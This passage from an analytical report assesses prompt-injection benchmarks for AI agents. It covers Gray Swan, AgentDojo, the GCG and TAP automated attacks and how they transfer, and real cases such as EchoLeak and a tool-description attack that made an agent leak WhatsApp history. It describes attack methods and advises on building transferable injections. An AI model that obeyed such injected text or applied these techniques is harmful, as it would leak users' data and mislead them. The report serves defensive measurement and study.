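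The comparison isn't fair, so it doesn't show that the new model is almost immune. The classifier determined which requests each model received, and it may have sent the most effective attacks to Opus 4.8. Shade had also trained against older Claude models, which would make its attacks more effective against Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 4.8 answered 23% of requests, the two models had nearly identical rates (0.06% and 0.07%).

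In this case, a protection against misuse by hackers appears to have increased another danger, although people often assume that the protections developers add make a full product safer than the bare model. A company choosing an assistant therefore needs figures for the product it will run, with the fallback on.

### Comparing one company with another

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the strongest model from a company other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which attackers broke 9.2% of the time within 15 tries. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests itself, and Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because those do worse on attacks tailored to them. Claude's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection safeguards and, as Anthropic understands it,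 reached the others through public services that may have had some.

The same model's score on this benchmark changes between editions. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers broke Opus 5 within 15 tries 2.0% of the time. In September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the figure was 4.8%. Comparing a July score with a September one would therefore show a decline in robustness that may be entirely due to the harder test.

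OpenAI reports robustness, so higher scores are better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's October results for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the second score is the share of attacks that failed, 2.87% succeeded. OpenAI used different attacks, so this rate can't be meaningfully ranked against those for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, though it would fall between them. The gap between OpenAI's two scores is more useful because it suggests that GPT-6 Sol resists injections from a user much better than injections in a web page or an email.

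The security vendor PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modeled on ones the company has found in real systems. PromptArmor benefits from finding weaknesses that others miss, so the claim needs confirmation, but it is plausible given how a stronger attacker changed the coding results.

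Tests also differ in whether they count a partial hijacking, like most of those in WASP, as a successful attack. A company might care about partial hijackings as well as complete ones, because an agent that opens a thief's link but stops before paying has still been misled.

### Adding up repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

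P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term in parentheses is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. If each email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (P = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Repeated attempts to mislead an agent aren't independent, and treating them as if they were can greatly overstate how quickly one will succeed. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

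One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks never work on half of an assistant's tasks, and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of working. The average success rate is still 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts per task will break about 63% of the tasks. The attacker would actually break about 43%, and could never break more than 50%. Whenever tasks differ in difficulty like this, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates how many will break. In the older coding test, nine scenarios remained unbroken after 200 attempts each, although practically none should have at a uniform success rate of 9.26%.

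Attackers can learn from each failure and improve their next attempt. Defenders can learn too, and might block a sender after the third suspicious email. The formula ignores both effects, so it is a rough guide to how risk grows and shouldn't replace a test with many attempts.

Failures are also not independent when a thief sends the same text to many companies. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. If those agents run on the same model, they will tend to fail together, with most emails fooling none of them and an occasional one fooling nearly all. The average number of victims per email could be the same as with independent failures, but the worst email would do far more damage.

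### Automated attacks on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the defense results above, pairs ordinary tasks in four domains (office work, banking, travel and Slack) with attackers' goals, making more than 900 combinations. It places the hostile text where an outsider could have written it, such as the body of an email. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a message or moving money, so an agent that only says it will comply doesn't count as hijacked.

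*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) compared two ways of generating attacks on 80 of these pairs. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to change individual tokens around a command, so it requires access to the model's weights. The resulting text is usually gibberish. In TAP, one language model writes readable attacks, another scores them, and the first revises the most promising ones. This requires only the target's responses.

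TAP did much better than GCG. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP's best version succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GCG's. GCG worked about as well when the researchers replaced its calculations, which use the model's weights, with random changes. Keeping the weights secret may therefore offer little protection against attacks like these.

TAP succeeded against GPT-5, the strongest target, in 4.7% of runs, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Hofer and colleagues made four independently optimized injections and ran each of them six times on every pair. The 30% must include those repeats, because running each injection only once, at an average success rate of 4.7%, could break at most 18.8% of pairs. If every run had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, 24 runs would break about 68% of pairs, so here too some tasks were much harder to break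 than others.

Success rates depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of TAP's general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Some attacking models refused to write attacks, and a few wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. A low success rate can therefore reflect an incompetent or unwilling attacker, and attacks on the same target may succeed more often as attacking models improve.

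### How well attacks transfer

A real attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask for, so Hofer and colleagues also tested attacks on tasks they had not been optimized for. They developed these attacks on 18 task pairs from three of AgentDojo's domains and kept the travel domain for testing. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's attacks worked nearly as well on travel as on familiar tasks. On GPT-5, they worked on new combinations of tasks within the three domains but never on travel.

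Hofer and colleagues tested whether GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B would also work on seven other models. The general-purpose version succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on the larger Qwen3-32B. It succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that attacks optimized on small open models do not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5.

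That conclusion is too broad, since they tested it only with GCG's gibberish. Readable attacks seem to transfer between models much better. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's best emails, written against one company's model, worked on two other companies' models most of the time, and Gray Swan filled a benchmark with attacks that transferred well. An attacker who needs an injection for a closed model would do better to develop it on another strong model than on a small one.

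### Injections in real traffic

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works once an agent encounters it, but it is harder to establish how often agents encounter attacks. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report in which the security company Check Point found that detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts it observed. The same account describes attackers planting malicious configuration files that agents load repeatedly across sessions, which matches the routes into coding agents' contexts that Li and colleagues found.

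The rise is probably real, but the 1% is the share of traffic that detectors flagged, not the share of agents that attackers hijacked. A detection may be an attack that failed, a researcher's test or a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in 200, false alarms alone would come to half a percent of traffic. Detectors also miss attacks that don't look like commands. The true rate could be higher or lower than the detected one, and other companies' traffic may differ.

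Even a very low success rate can produce many successful injections across many users. If a company's assistant encountered one injection a day, and each had a 0.1% chance of working, the company would expect one success in about three years. Ten thousand such companies would together expect ten a day. These averages would be the same even if the successes came in clusters.

Public cases show the possible consequences of misleading an agent better than they show how often it happens. Cross recounts that EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an indirect injection could take data out of a company without any action by the user. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool that offered a random daily fact. The tool later changed its own description to text that the agent read as guidance on using a legitimate WhatsApp tool, and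 the agent sent the user's message history to an attacker. SmarterArticles notes that asking for approval didn't protect the user, who had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

Neither demonstration is evidence that criminals have stolen anything the same way. According to Cross, IBM puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. That average covers only attacks that became breaches, so a company can't use it to estimate its own risk without knowing how many attacks don't. The evidence may also miss attacks that victims don't notice. Microsoft caught companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, and a user steered toward the wrong product may never find out.

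### What the standard tests leave out

Anthropic measures how often a model follows an injected instruction, and AgentDojo's original attacks are also instructions. The low rates in system cards therefore mostly describe instruction injection and are a poor guide to how often forged data misleads agents. To test forged data, Choi and colleagues had to add their own cases to AgentDojo.

AgentDojo's check also looks for a particular unauthorized action. If an outsider's text leads an assistant to recommend a worse supplier, the bank balance and the outbox stay the same, so the check misses the attack. A test confined to one short session would miss a false approval that survives compaction, or a note that causes harm a month later. Attacks through tool descriptions or startup files need separate tests, because a benchmark that puts hostile text only in emails and documents doesn't cover them.

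False claims about an agent's circumstances are the hardest to test. If every claim of prior approval in a benchmark is false, an assistant can get a perfect score by rejecting them all. A fair test needs matched cases in which the same claim is sometimes true, and the agent needs some way to check it. Wang and colleagues found that most benchmark tasks spell out what the user wants, so ordinary utility scores don't reveal this indiscriminate distrust.
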